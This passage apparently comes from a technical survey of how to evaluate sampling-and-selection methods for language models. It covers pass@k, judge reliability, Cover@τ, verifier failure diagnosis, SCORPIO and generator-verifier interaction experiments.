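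A human audit supports the explanation based on difficulty. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had annotators read solutions from Llama and Qwen models. For the same model, a larger share of the right answers had flawed reasoning on harder benchmarks. On 90 AIME problems, flawed solutions also made up a larger share of the successes under pass@k than under best-of-N, so the gap between the two scores shrank when only sound solutions counted. Part of the apparent selection gap therefore came from right answers with bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't test the newer models that write long chains of reasoning, and they were able to use human checks only on small sets.

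### Requiring sound reasoning

A dispute about reinforcement learning led researchers to propose stricter versions of pass@k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further by rewarding right answers. The further-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them at large k. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 samples. They concluded that the training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Others objected that some of the base models' extra successes might be luck.

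Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT is short for "chain of thought"). It uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a candidate as correct only if its final answer is right and a language model acting as judge approves its reasoning.

The judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, read each chain several times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which accepted a chain if at least one reading, a majority, or all of them approved it. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on easier benchmarks.

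The measure works only if the judge notices bad reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and showing them to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge approved.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
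| One wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer, reasoning unchanged | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on the judges' verdicts. The two larger judges reacted mostly to mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer, and the original judge approved most solutions even when the two didn't match. CoT-Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points below pass@64 on older models, but only 4.1 points below on newer ones. Some of the remaining gap came from judges that ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

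Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient reader might treat one altered number as a slip. They also did not test a top-tier model from any lab as a judge. Still, their results are a good reason to test a judge on planted errors before relying on CoT-Pass@K. Their planted-error test used about a sixth as many judge tokens as their main comparison.

Even a fairly good judge would be unreliable at large k, because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves just one chain. If 30 chains reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of approving each, the chance that it approves at least one is 96%. Requiring several approvals of the same chain helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one reading to the next.

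Anyone who uses the stricter standard for pass@k must also use it for selected accuracy, because pass@k is an upper bound on selected accuracy only if both scores use the same grader.

### Requiring more than one success

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, a measure that needs no judge. It is the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the candidates are correct. Suppose model A gets every problem right in half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At large k, pass@k is about 100% for A and 50% for B, but Cover@0.8 is zero for A and 50% for B.

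The paper also proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\,d\tau$$

At k = 100, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7%.

The threshold has to be well above the guessing rate. With 16 random guesses on a four-option question, there is a 60% chance that at least a quarter are right, but only a 3% chance that at least half are. So Cover@0.25 would count most guessed questions as solved, while Cover@0.5 would count very few.

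Cover@τ needs no extra work once the grader has labeled every candidate, but it discards real successes that are rare, and those are often the reason for drawing many samples. A good selector can return the only correct candidate in a pool, so selected accuracy can exceed Cover@τ, and the selection gap should still be calculated from pass@k. Cover@τ is more useful as a warning. If it is far below pass@k even when τ is just above the guessing rate, someone should read the rare successes.

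### Reading rare successes by hand

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On grade-school math, the untrained model had 25 such problems, and it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, it did so for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. So the model had really solved most of these problems at least once, although the AIME sample is tiny.

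The right test for coverage is whether at least one of a problem's candidates has a sound derivation. Yue and Qu read only one candidate with the right answer per problem in their audit, so the others may include sound derivations. If a problem has ten candidates with the right answer, and each independently has a 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 97%.

Grading errors are also concentrated in problems with few successes. Suppose the grader that passes 1% of wrong answers checks 100 candidates for a problem the model can't solve. If the problem gets credit, there is a 97% chance that it has three or fewer successes. Reading every success for problems with one to three of them would therefore catch nearly all the false credit, provided that the errors are spread evenly across problems. A problem with unusually weak tests can have many false successes, so reading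 a few from the other problems is also worthwhile.

To keep false credit below 1% of unsolved problems at k = 100, the grader must pass fewer than one wrong candidate in 10,000. Checking 300 wrong candidates and finding no false pass shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks, again with no false pass.

### When there is no reliable grader

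People can grade a small evaluation without reading every candidate. They first grade the returned answer for each problem. If it is correct, the problem is also covered. If it is wrong, they search the rest of the pool until they find a correct candidate or run out. In the earlier example with 200 problems and 16 candidates each, the selector succeeded on 90 problems, so graders would search the other 110 pools. They would grade at most 1,850 candidates in total instead of 3,200, and fewer when many candidates share an answer. This fully separates generation failures from selection failures, but only for k = 16.

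A language model can grade more cheaply, but its error rates should be measured on expert-labeled answers. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to judge geometry answers from the problem, the given facts and a proposed number, without any reasoning. Of the answers it rejected with high confidence, 78.4% were wrong and 21.6% were correct. If possible, the grading model should also come from a different family than the verifier, since related models may make the same mistakes.

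Known error rates allow a correction to selected accuracy. If the grader passes a share e of wrong answers and fails a share d of correct ones, then

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - e}{1 - d - e}$$

If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a measured selected-answer accuracy of 45% corrects to about 47%. These error rates have to be measured on the answers the selector returns, because a selector tends to pick convincing candidates, and the grader may miss more of the wrong answers among them. Pass@k has no equally simple correction, because it depends on how the grading errors are spread across problems. It is safer to check the problems with few successes by hand, or to keep k small.

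Evaluators can build a better grader for some tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that a proof checker can grade it, although someone then has to check the translation. Tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so pass@k is meaningful only after evaluators agree on what counts as a success. A different standard can change both the coverage shortfall and the selection gap.

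## Finding the cause of a selection failure

In a selection failure, the pool has a correct candidate but the selector returns a wrong one. If the grader was right about both, the correct answer may have too few votes, the verifier's evidence may not separate it from the wrong answers, the selection rule may use good evidence poorly, or the scores may vary randomly between runs. These causes need different remedies, and the saved pools are enough to tell most of them apart.

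Counting the selection failures first shows how much better selection could help. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) covers 150 questions, with 16 responses to each from three models. Majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time, so a correct answer was available in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. Keeping only the five most frequent answers to each question reduced the share of cases with a correct answer only slightly, so a verifier would rarely need to compare more than five. In contrast, better selection could have improved Guan and Du's knockout tournament very little on HMMT, a US math competition, when GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates. The tournament passed over a correct candidate on only 1.1% of the problems, while 57% had no correct candidate.

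### Compare selectors on mixed pools

If all the candidates in a pool are correct, or all are wrong, every selector gets the same result. Only mixed pools, which hold both kinds, can show a difference. If m is the share of problems with mixed pools and B is the selector's accuracy on them, then

$$\text{selection gap} = m\,(1-B)$$

In the earlier invented test of 200 problems, 110 pools are mixed and the selector succeeds on 50 of them, so the gap is 0.55 × (1 − 50/110) = 0.30. The gap can shrink because the selector improved or because the benchmark got easier and fewer pools were mixed. B, the selector's success rate on mixed pools, doesn't depend on how many pools are mixed, but it still depends on how many candidates in each pool are correct, so it needs to be compared with the success rate of a random pick.

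*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reports selection accuracy this way. The generator, a small Qwen3 model, wrote 32 candidates per problem. The verifier was a second model trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from a question and its answer. It scores a candidate by how likely the candidate's reasoning is, given the answer it reached. Korman tested the verifier on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target.

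| Mixed pools | Number | Random pick | Majority vote | Korman's verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 56.1% | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Countdown, correct candidates in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct candidates in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
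| GSM8K, correct candidates in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, the vote and the verifier succeed almost equally often overall, but they fail on different problems. Compared with the vote, the verifier succeeded on about 27 more of the pools where correct candidates were in the minority and on about 23 fewer of the others. An evaluator who saw only the totals would probably conclude that the verifier adds nothing.

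On the Countdown pools where correct answers were in the minority, the vote did twice as well as a random pick, probably because the wrong answers were scattered. The verifier's success on Countdown has limited practical value, since a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals its target.

### Count the correct candidates

Yue and Qu, whose audit found that most of the right answers they checked had unsupported derivations, also studied how selection depends on the number of correct candidates. For each of 441 geometry problems, the generator received the question and a list of the given facts, and produced 16 candidates at temperature 0.8.

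The verifier was another copy of the generator's base model. Yue and Qu trained it on 31,701 labeled solutions to predict whether the final answer was correct, and used its probability of answering "Yes" as the score. They averaged the results over three training runs of the generator and three of the verifier.

A single candidate was right 24.2% of the time, and pass@16 was 68.9%. Majority vote scored 33.6%, best-of-16 scored 36.5% and a score-weighted vote scored 38.0%, which leaves a selection gap of 30.9 points. Here are the same results by the number of correct candidates in the pool:

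| Correct candidates out of 16 | Problems, roughly | Majority vote | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 137 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60 | 0% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 32 | 0% | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 212 | 69.9% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

The weighted vote passed over a correct candidate on about 136 problems, and about 85 of those had only one or two correct candidates.

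To see why voting hurts rare answers, consider the weight that an answer gets in Yue and Qu's vote. The vote raises each candidate's calibrated score $v_i$ to a power α before adding:

$$\text{weight} = \sum_i v_i^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0, the rule is majority vote. As α grows, the highest score dominates and the rule approaches best-of-N. Yue and Qu used α = 2 for two of their verifiers and α = 1 for the third.

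Suppose α is 2 and only one candidate has the correct answer, with a score of 0.9. That answer's weight is 0.9², or 0.81. If five candidates share a wrong answer and score 0.45 each, that answer's weight is 5 × 0.45², or about 1.01. The wrong answer is selected even though the verifier scored the correct candidate twice as high as each of the five. When α is 2, a lone candidate beats m candidates that share an answer and a score only if its score is more than √m times as high as theirs.

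The same arithmetic favors common answers. If five correct candidates score 0.6 each and one wrong candidate scores 0.9, best-of-N returns the wrong one. The weighted vote sums the squared scores, which gives the correct answer 1.80 and the wrong one 0.81, so it picks the correct answer.

Changing the selection rule would close only a small part of the gap, though. Even if the system could use best-of-16 for pools with one or two correct candidates and the weighted vote for the rest, the figures in the table imply that its accuracy would rise only from 38.0% to about 40.3%. Most of the remaining 29-point gap is probably due to the scores themselves.

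A low count may also indicate a hard problem, on which the verifier would do poorly anyway. Yue and Qu partly controlled for this with 75 problems that had one or two correct candidates in one run of the generator and three or more in another. On these problems, the weighted vote was right 14.4% of the time with the low count and 39.1% with the high count, so the difference remains on the same problems. However, 39.1% is far below the 75.6% for all pools with three or more, which suggests that difficulty matters too. Different runs also produce different solutions, some of which may be easier to judge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the count.

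The table helps explain why extra samples barely improved the selected answers on these problems. Going from 8 candidates to 16 raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote's accuracy only rose from 37.9% to 38.0%. Over the three runs of the generator, 114 pools gained their first correct candidate. When the generator fails a problem eight times in a row, it usually succeeds only once or twice in the next eight attempts, and selection almost always fails on pools with so few correct candidates. The extra candidates also broke 39 answers while fixing 42, by a majority of the verifiers.

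If rare answers are losing because they have few votes, one remedy is to hide the vote counts from the judge. Agrawal and colleagues group the candidates by answer and show the judge one representative solution for each, so an answer with one vote starts level with an answer that has three. Hiding the counts also discards useful information when the common answer is right, so this method makes most sense with a strong judge.

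### Test the correct candidate against the best wrong one

Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yue and Qu measure this directly. For each mixed pool, they calculate

$$\text{margin} = \max_{\text{correct}} v_i - \max_{\text{wrong}} v_i$$

and report how often the margin is positive. This test doesn't involve votes, so it shows whether the verifier can find a correct candidate when it has to compete with the most convincing mistake.

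The chance level is the share of correct candidates in the pool, not 50%, because each of the 16 candidates would be equally likely to come first if the scores had nothing to do with correctness. It is 1/16 with one correct candidate and 2/16 with two. For larger counts, it is the average share over the pools.

| Correct candidates out of 16 | Chance level | Correct candidate wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
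| 1 | 6.25% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 26.6% |
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 66.8% |

The verifier did better than chance in every row, but when the generator had found only one correct answer, the verifier still picked a wrong one about 85% of the time. Over all mixed pools, it picked a correct candidate 52.2% of the time. The chance level for this mixture of pools is roughly 34%, so comparing 52.2% with 50% would wrongly suggest that the verifier is useless.

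The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 on these problems, which gives the opposite impression because it means a random correct candidate usually outscored a random wrong one. If the scores of correct and wrong candidates for each problem followed two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the same ROC area, a lone correct candidate would beat all 15 wrong ones about 35% of the time, more than twice the observed rate.

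One likely reason for the difference is that the area is calculated from the candidates for all the problems together. A verifier can raise it by scoring every candidate high on easy problems and low on hard ones, but this doesn't help selection, which only compares candidates for the same problem.

If the correct candidate wins at close to the chance level, changing the selection rule won't help much, and the verifier needs better information or training. Yue and Qu tried training the verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. On 81 geometry problems held out from training, this raised the win rate by 7 points and weighted-vote accuracy from 39.5% to 44.4%. But accuracy fell by 9.2 points on an older set of hard problems. Adding more of the older data to training kept the gain and reduced the loss to 3.8 points.

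Rare correct answers can be hard for a stronger model to recognize too. When GPT-5.4 judged Yue and Qu's geometry answers without any reasoning, the correct answer beat a wrong one in 78.4% of 125 pairs, counting ties as half. That rate was 35.3%, below chance, when the correct answer had appeared only once in its pool.

### Is the evidence weak, or does the rule waste it?

Selection may fail because the verifier gives the selector too little information to find a correct candidate, or because the selector uses sufficient information badly. Galanti and colleagues separated these two causes for programs selected by running model-written tests.

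They call the pattern of tests that a program passes and fails its signature. If two programs have the same signature, no rule that looks only at the test results can tell them apart. Suppose a system has five programs and three tests, and the third test expects the wrong output:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | pass | pass | fail | correct |
| B | pass | pass | fail | correct |
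| C | pass | pass | fail | wrong |
| D | pass | pass | pass | wrong |
| E | pass | fail | fail | wrong |

A rule that counts passes returns D, which is wrong. The signature oracle is a hypothetical selector that always picks the best signature for each problem but can't distinguish programs that share it. Here it would choose from A, B and C at random and be right two times out of three. A perfect selector would always be right. So on this problem, counting passes loses 67 percentage points by using the test results poorly, and the other 33 because the tests don't separate the wrong program among A, B and C from the two correct ones.

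Galanti and colleagues ran this analysis on four programming benchmarks, with 500 programs per task from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also wrote the tests. Their selector, CodeT, looks for groups of programs that agree on the tests, instead of just counting passes. In the example, it would choose from the group of three. The error rate splits into three parts:

- The distance from CodeT to the signature oracle is the loss from poor use of the test results.
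- The distance from the signature oracle to pass@500 is the loss from tests that don't separate correct programs from wrong ones.
- The distance from pass@500 to 100% is the coverage shortfall.

| Benchmark | Selected accuracy | Poor use of results | Weak tests | No correct candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7 points | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3 points | 5.4 points | 6.1 points |
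| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7 points | 8.9 points | 57.1 points |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0 points | 18.6 points | 19.7 points |

BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench lose a similar amount to the selection rule, but their other losses differ. On BigCodeBench, weak tests cause nearly three quarters of the selection gap, since many correct and wrong programs behave identically on them. A separate result with 50 programs per task from a compressed version of the same model supports this, as replacing the model's own tests with tests taken from the benchmark raised accuracy from 53.5% to 67.9%. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among 500, so even perfect tests and a perfect rule would leave most of the errors.

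Formatting can cause part of such a shortfall. Galanti and colleagues found that three versions of another Qwen model put their LiveCodeBench programs in the expected code block only about a quarter of the time. For 78 to 93 of the 175 tasks, depending on the version, none of the 50 attempts had the right format, so the grader could not accept any of them.

The loss from the rule is an upper limit on what a better rule could gain, because the oracle uses the answer key to pick a signature. If a correct program fails most of the tests because the tests are wrong, the oracle still selects it, but a rule without the answer key would have no basis for doing so. The oracle can also make the tests look more useful than they are. A test that checks something irrelevant, such as the exact wording of an error message, could happen to separate a correct program from incorrect ones that otherwise share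 its signature. With many such tests, every program could have its own signature, and the oracle would reach pass@k without any useful evidence. The loss from weak tests may therefore be larger than the table shows.

For the same reason, the method suits verifiers with coarse outputs, such as test results or yes-or-no verdicts. When every candidate has a different numerical score, the oracle is just a perfect selector.

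A better selection rule can still be worth trying, because it needs no new samples or tests. With 50 programs per task on MBPP+, CodeT beat counting passes by 6.1 points for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and by 3.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gains for the two largest models were within the margin of error, as were all the differences on HumanEval+.

If the tests are the problem, the system needs tests on inputs that the current ones miss. Galanti and colleagues mention S*, a method that generates inputs on which candidates behave differently. Using a larger model to write the tests barely helped on MBPP+ and HumanEval+.

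It helps to check that the tests ran before blaming their content. When three versions of a Qwen model wrote LiveCodeBench tests as a JSON array, at most 2.3% of the tasks had usable tests, because most replies hit the length limit before the array was complete. When the models wrote one test per line instead, 51% to 98% of the tasks had usable tests, because the program could keep the tests finished before the limit.

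### Is the error random or consistent?

Averaging more scores will help if a wrong candidate wins because the judge's scores vary from call to call, but it will make the mistake more certain if the judge usually scores that candidate above the correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by repeating the whole scoring procedure 20 times on the same candidate pools.

For one correct and one wrong candidate, let w be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. This splits into two parts:

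$$w = w^2 + w(1-w)$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging w over all pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate in a pool gives the ranking error, and averaging each part over the same pairs gives that error's squared bias and variance.

In this invented example, a judge scores one correct and one wrong candidate. Each candidate's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and they average 7 for the correct candidate and 6 for the wrong one. The last two rows swap the averages, so the wrong candidate scores higher on average.

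| Case | Wrong one scores higher (w) | Squared bias | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prefers the correct one, one score each | 36% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Judge prefers the correct one, average of 20 scores | 6% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Judge prefers the wrong one, one score each | 64% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Judge prefers the wrong one, average of 20 scores | 94% | 0.89 | 0.05 |

Averaging lowers the variance by the same amount whether the judge prefers the correct candidate or the wrong one. This almost eliminates the error in the first case and makes it almost certain in the second.

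The term "bias" is a little misleading when there are few scores. A judge that scores at random has a w of 0.5, which splits into 0.25 of squared bias and 0.25 of variance, although it has no consistent preference. In the first two rows, the squared bias falls even though the judge's underlying average score stays the same. The squared bias that remains as the number of scores grows is the useful evidence of consistent error.

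Estimating the two parts needs a small correction. If the pair is in the wrong order in a share $\hat w$ of R repetitions, then $\hat w^2$ overestimates the squared bias on average, so Buvanesh and colleagues use

$$\hat w^2 - \frac{\hat w(1-\hat w)}{R-1}$$

and assign the rest of $\hat w$ to the variance. If the wrong candidate comes out ahead in 6 of 20 repetitions, the squared bias is 0.079 and the variance is 0.221.

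### Repeated judging and the SCORPIO method

Buvanesh and colleagues used the split to design a scoring method called SCORPIO. It shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four and has the judge rate each candidate in a group from 1 to 10 in a single call. It repeats this with new random groups and returns the candidate with the highest average rating. With 128 candidates, each round takes 32 calls.

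SCORPIO was tested on math, programming and puzzles with two open models, each judging its own 128 candidates per problem. On math and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the better of two alternatives: scoring candidates one at a time, and a tournament that pairs candidates with similar scores. On programming, all three methods did about equally well.

More rounds removed much of the noise but left a large selection gap. Going from 10 rounds to 20 lowered the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. By then, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate it would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. Selected accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Squared bias also leveled off in their test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on terminal tasks.

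One of the math problems produced a consistent error. It gives three equations for positive numbers x, y and z, and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. The equations still hold if the logarithms of x, y and z all change sign, so xyz can be either 576 or 1/576, and the answer is 1/576. Of the 128 candidates, 45 gave this answer, but 67 gave 576 by assuming that all three numbers are greater than 1, so majority vote chose the wrong answer.

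When the judge scored one of these wrong solutions separately from the others, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 attempts, so more attempts would not have helped. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 attempts. In one group with three wrong solutions and one correct one, the judge found that the answers differed, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and rated the correct solution 10 and the others 1.

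Comparing candidates can therefore reduce consistent error, but it probably works less well when the correct answer is rare. If 45 of 128 candidates are correct, a wrong candidate has a 73% chance of being in a group of four with at least one correct candidate. If only one is correct, the chance is 2.4%, and most groups would have no correct answer to compare against. Sorting the candidates by answer first, then putting different answers in the same group, would avoid this. Larger groups are another option, but groups of eight increased the squared bias on the programming problems.

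Ranking error also differs from selection failure because it counts every pair equally, while the selected answer depends on the few highest scores. A simpler check is to rerun the selector 20 times on each mixed pool where it failed. If it returns a correct candidate in some runs, noise is at least part of the cause. If it always returns the same wrong answer, more scoring of the same kind won't help, and the system needs a different way of comparing candidates or a different judge.

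### Other sources of noise and consistent error

A judge's preference for a position in the prompt is also a consistent error. *Selecting or Solving?* reports that on questions about videos, weak verifiers relied on an answer's position instead of the video. Shuffling the candidates between calls turns this preference into noise, which averaging can remove. Shuffling also reveals the preference, because the judge keeps choosing the same position when the candidate there changes.

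In a knockout tournament, the draw can also cause a selection failure. Guan and Du read through their tournament's selection failures and found two recurring causes. In some matches, the judges disagreed and a narrow majority favored the wrong candidate. In others, a correct candidate met another strong one early and was eliminated before the final. Replaying the tournament from saved verdicts with different draws will show how often the result changes.

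Majority votes can also go wrong by chance or consistently. A large enough vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer, even if it is wrong, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves, but a small vote can miss it by chance. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a limit on the role of chance. If the model has A possible answers and the most likely one leads the next by γ, a vote over k samples returns the most likely answer with a probability of at least

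$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-k\gamma^2/2}$$

If there are five possible answers and the model's most likely answer leads the next by 30 percentage points, a majority vote over 100 samples has at least a 95% chance of picking that answer. For 16 samples, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. An easy way to check a small vote is to draw a second pool of samples. If the same wrong answer wins again by a wide margin, it is probably the model's most likely answer, and adding more votes would not correct the mistake.

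### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists the checks roughly in order of how much work they take. Most need only the saved candidates, labels and scores. Several causes can affect the same system, so it helps to apply one remedy at a time and remeasure accuracy on the mixed pools after each one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many candidates have no score, or many tasks have no usable tests | The verifier's output is cut off or unreadable | Fix the format or length limit and score the saved pools again |
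| Best-of-N finds rare correct answers that the weighted vote misses | Common wrong answers outweigh high scores | Judge each distinct answer once with the counts hidden, or increase α |
| The weighted vote finds common correct answers that best-of-N misses | One wrong candidate has a score that is too high | Use the weighted vote |
| The best correct candidate beats the best wrong one at close to the chance level | The scores contain little information about which candidate is correct | Train the verifier on correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, or replace it |
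| Correct and wrong programs have the same test results | The tests are too weak | Add tests on inputs where the candidates behave differently |
| The signature oracle is far above the selector | The rule may be wasting the test results | Try other rules on the saved results |
| The selected answer changes when the judge runs again | Noise | Average more scores |
| The same wrong answer wins every time | Consistent error | Show the judge different answers side by side, or change the judge |
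| The choice changes with the order of the candidates | Preference for a position | Shuffle the order and average |
| The winner changes with the tournament draw | Luck of the draw | Compare every pair, or combine several draws |

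## Testing the verdict by changing the generator or the verifier

The selection gap limits how much a better verifier could add on the same samples, but not how much a better generator could add, because a new generator replaces the samples. The new pools may contain more correct candidates, which makes selection easier, or more convincing mistakes, which makes it harder. Our earlier estimates of the gain from better generation assumed that conditional selection accuracy (A) stays the same, which we can only check by swapping the generator and measuring A again.

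### The two-by-two test

The test uses the current generator and verifier and the best available replacement for each. An evaluator measures all four generator-verifier pairings on the same problems, with the same k and the same grader. This takes only two sets of samples, one from each generator, because both verifiers can score the same samples.

Here are invented results for 200 problems with eight candidates each:

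| Generator | Pass@8 | Selected, current verifier | Selected, new verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| New | 74% | 47% | 66% |

If the budget allows only one change, the verifier is the better choice, because the available verifier adds 9 points and the available generator adds 5. Full coverage and a perfect verifier are both unattainable, but comparing them would favor working on the generator. In the current system, A is 42/60, or 70%, which is higher than pass@8, so full coverage would add 28 points and a perfect verifier would add 18.

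The new generator raises selected accuracy by only 5 points because selection gets harder. It raises pass@8 by 14 points, which would add 9.8 points to selected accuracy if A stayed at 70%. But A falls to 47/74, or 63.5%, which reduces the gain by 4.8 points.

The two replacements together add 24 points, 10 more than the sum of their separate gains. This extra amount is the interaction. If $S_{gv}$ is the selected accuracy with generator g and verifier v, where 1 is the current one and 2 is the new one, then

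$$\text{interaction} = S_{22} - S_{21} - S_{12} + S_{11}$$

which is 66 − 47 − 51 + 42 = 10. The new generator adds 5 points with the current verifier but 15 with the new one, so someone who tested it alone would miss most of its value. The interaction can also be negative, if both replacements fix the same problems. With 53% in the last cell, it would be −3, and the new generator would add only 2 points once the new verifier was in place.

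Comparing selection gaps would be misleading here, because with the current verifier the new generator widens the gap from 18 points to 27 even though the system gets more accurate.

The interaction combines four noisy scores, so its error is larger than a single score's. Suppose it is +1 on 40 of the 200 problems, −1 on 20 and zero on the rest. The 95% interval is then 10 ± 7.5 points. The paired bootstrap still works if you recalculate all four cells each time you resample the problems.

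A trained verifier may do badly on a new generator's solutions just because they look unfamiliar. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they initialized the verifier from the generator instead of the original pretrained model. They suspected that familiarity with the generator's style helps the verifier score its solutions. If results with a new generator are disappointing, it's worth retraining the verifier on that generator's solutions before giving up on the generator.

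### Experiments with model size

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues varied the generator and verifier sizes separately, using GPT-3 models on grade-school math. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. In the grid above, this compares $S_{21}$ with $S_{12}$, so enlarging the generator alone helped more than enlarging the verifier alone, but the comparison doesn't measure the interaction between the two changes.

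Verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. With small training sets, however, using a verifier was no better than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model.

Song and colleagues ran full grids. Each generator answered 1,320 grade-school problems 128 times, and each verifier scored every answer by the probability it gave to the label "Correct". The table shows how much more accurate the top-scoring answers were than all the answers together, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models. (This is the gain over pass@1, one of the two meanings of "generation-verification gap".)

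| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The gain mostly rises with the size of the verifier and falls with the size of the generator. Pass@1 is the same across each row, so differences in gain within a row equal differences in final accuracy. Replacing the 7B verifier with the 72B one adds 6.8 points for the 7B generator but 1.4 for the 72B generator. The interaction is therefore about −5.4 points, unlike in the invented example.

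Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a generator that is usually right leaves a verifier little room to improve accuracy. But the smallest verifier made the 72B generator's answers 4.1 points worse, so a small verifier needs testing before it is used with a strong generator.

How much a model gains from verifying its own answers also depends on the task. On trivia questions, accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41.5% for the largest, but self-verification never added a full point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking provides little new information. On small sudoku puzzles, self-verification added 17 points to the largest model's 8.8% accuracy and almost nothing to the others'.

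### Why a stronger generator can be harder to verify

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, looked separately at problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength. They used 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The verifier wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the solution. To measure how well verifiers caught errors, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that stronger generators' errors didn't come from harder problems than weaker generators' errors did.

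On math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, wrong solutions from weak models often contained contradictions, while those from strong models had an early mistake, such as a missed case, and were consistent with it from then on.

By the plateau formula, even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 1/0.32, or 3.1, for the weaker model and 1/0.83, or 1.2, for the stronger one. If the weaker model is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 65%, then 68% and 69% of their accepted solutions would be correct, so the stronger model's 25-point lead would almost disappear.

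Zhou and colleagues measured an effect of this kind with GPT-4o as the verifier. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B before verification and 2.5 points behind after it. Across whole subject areas, verification closed more than 30% of the gap for most pairs of weaker and stronger models. The scores after verification are the average accuracy of the accepted solutions, which is the accuracy a system would get by returning one of them at random.

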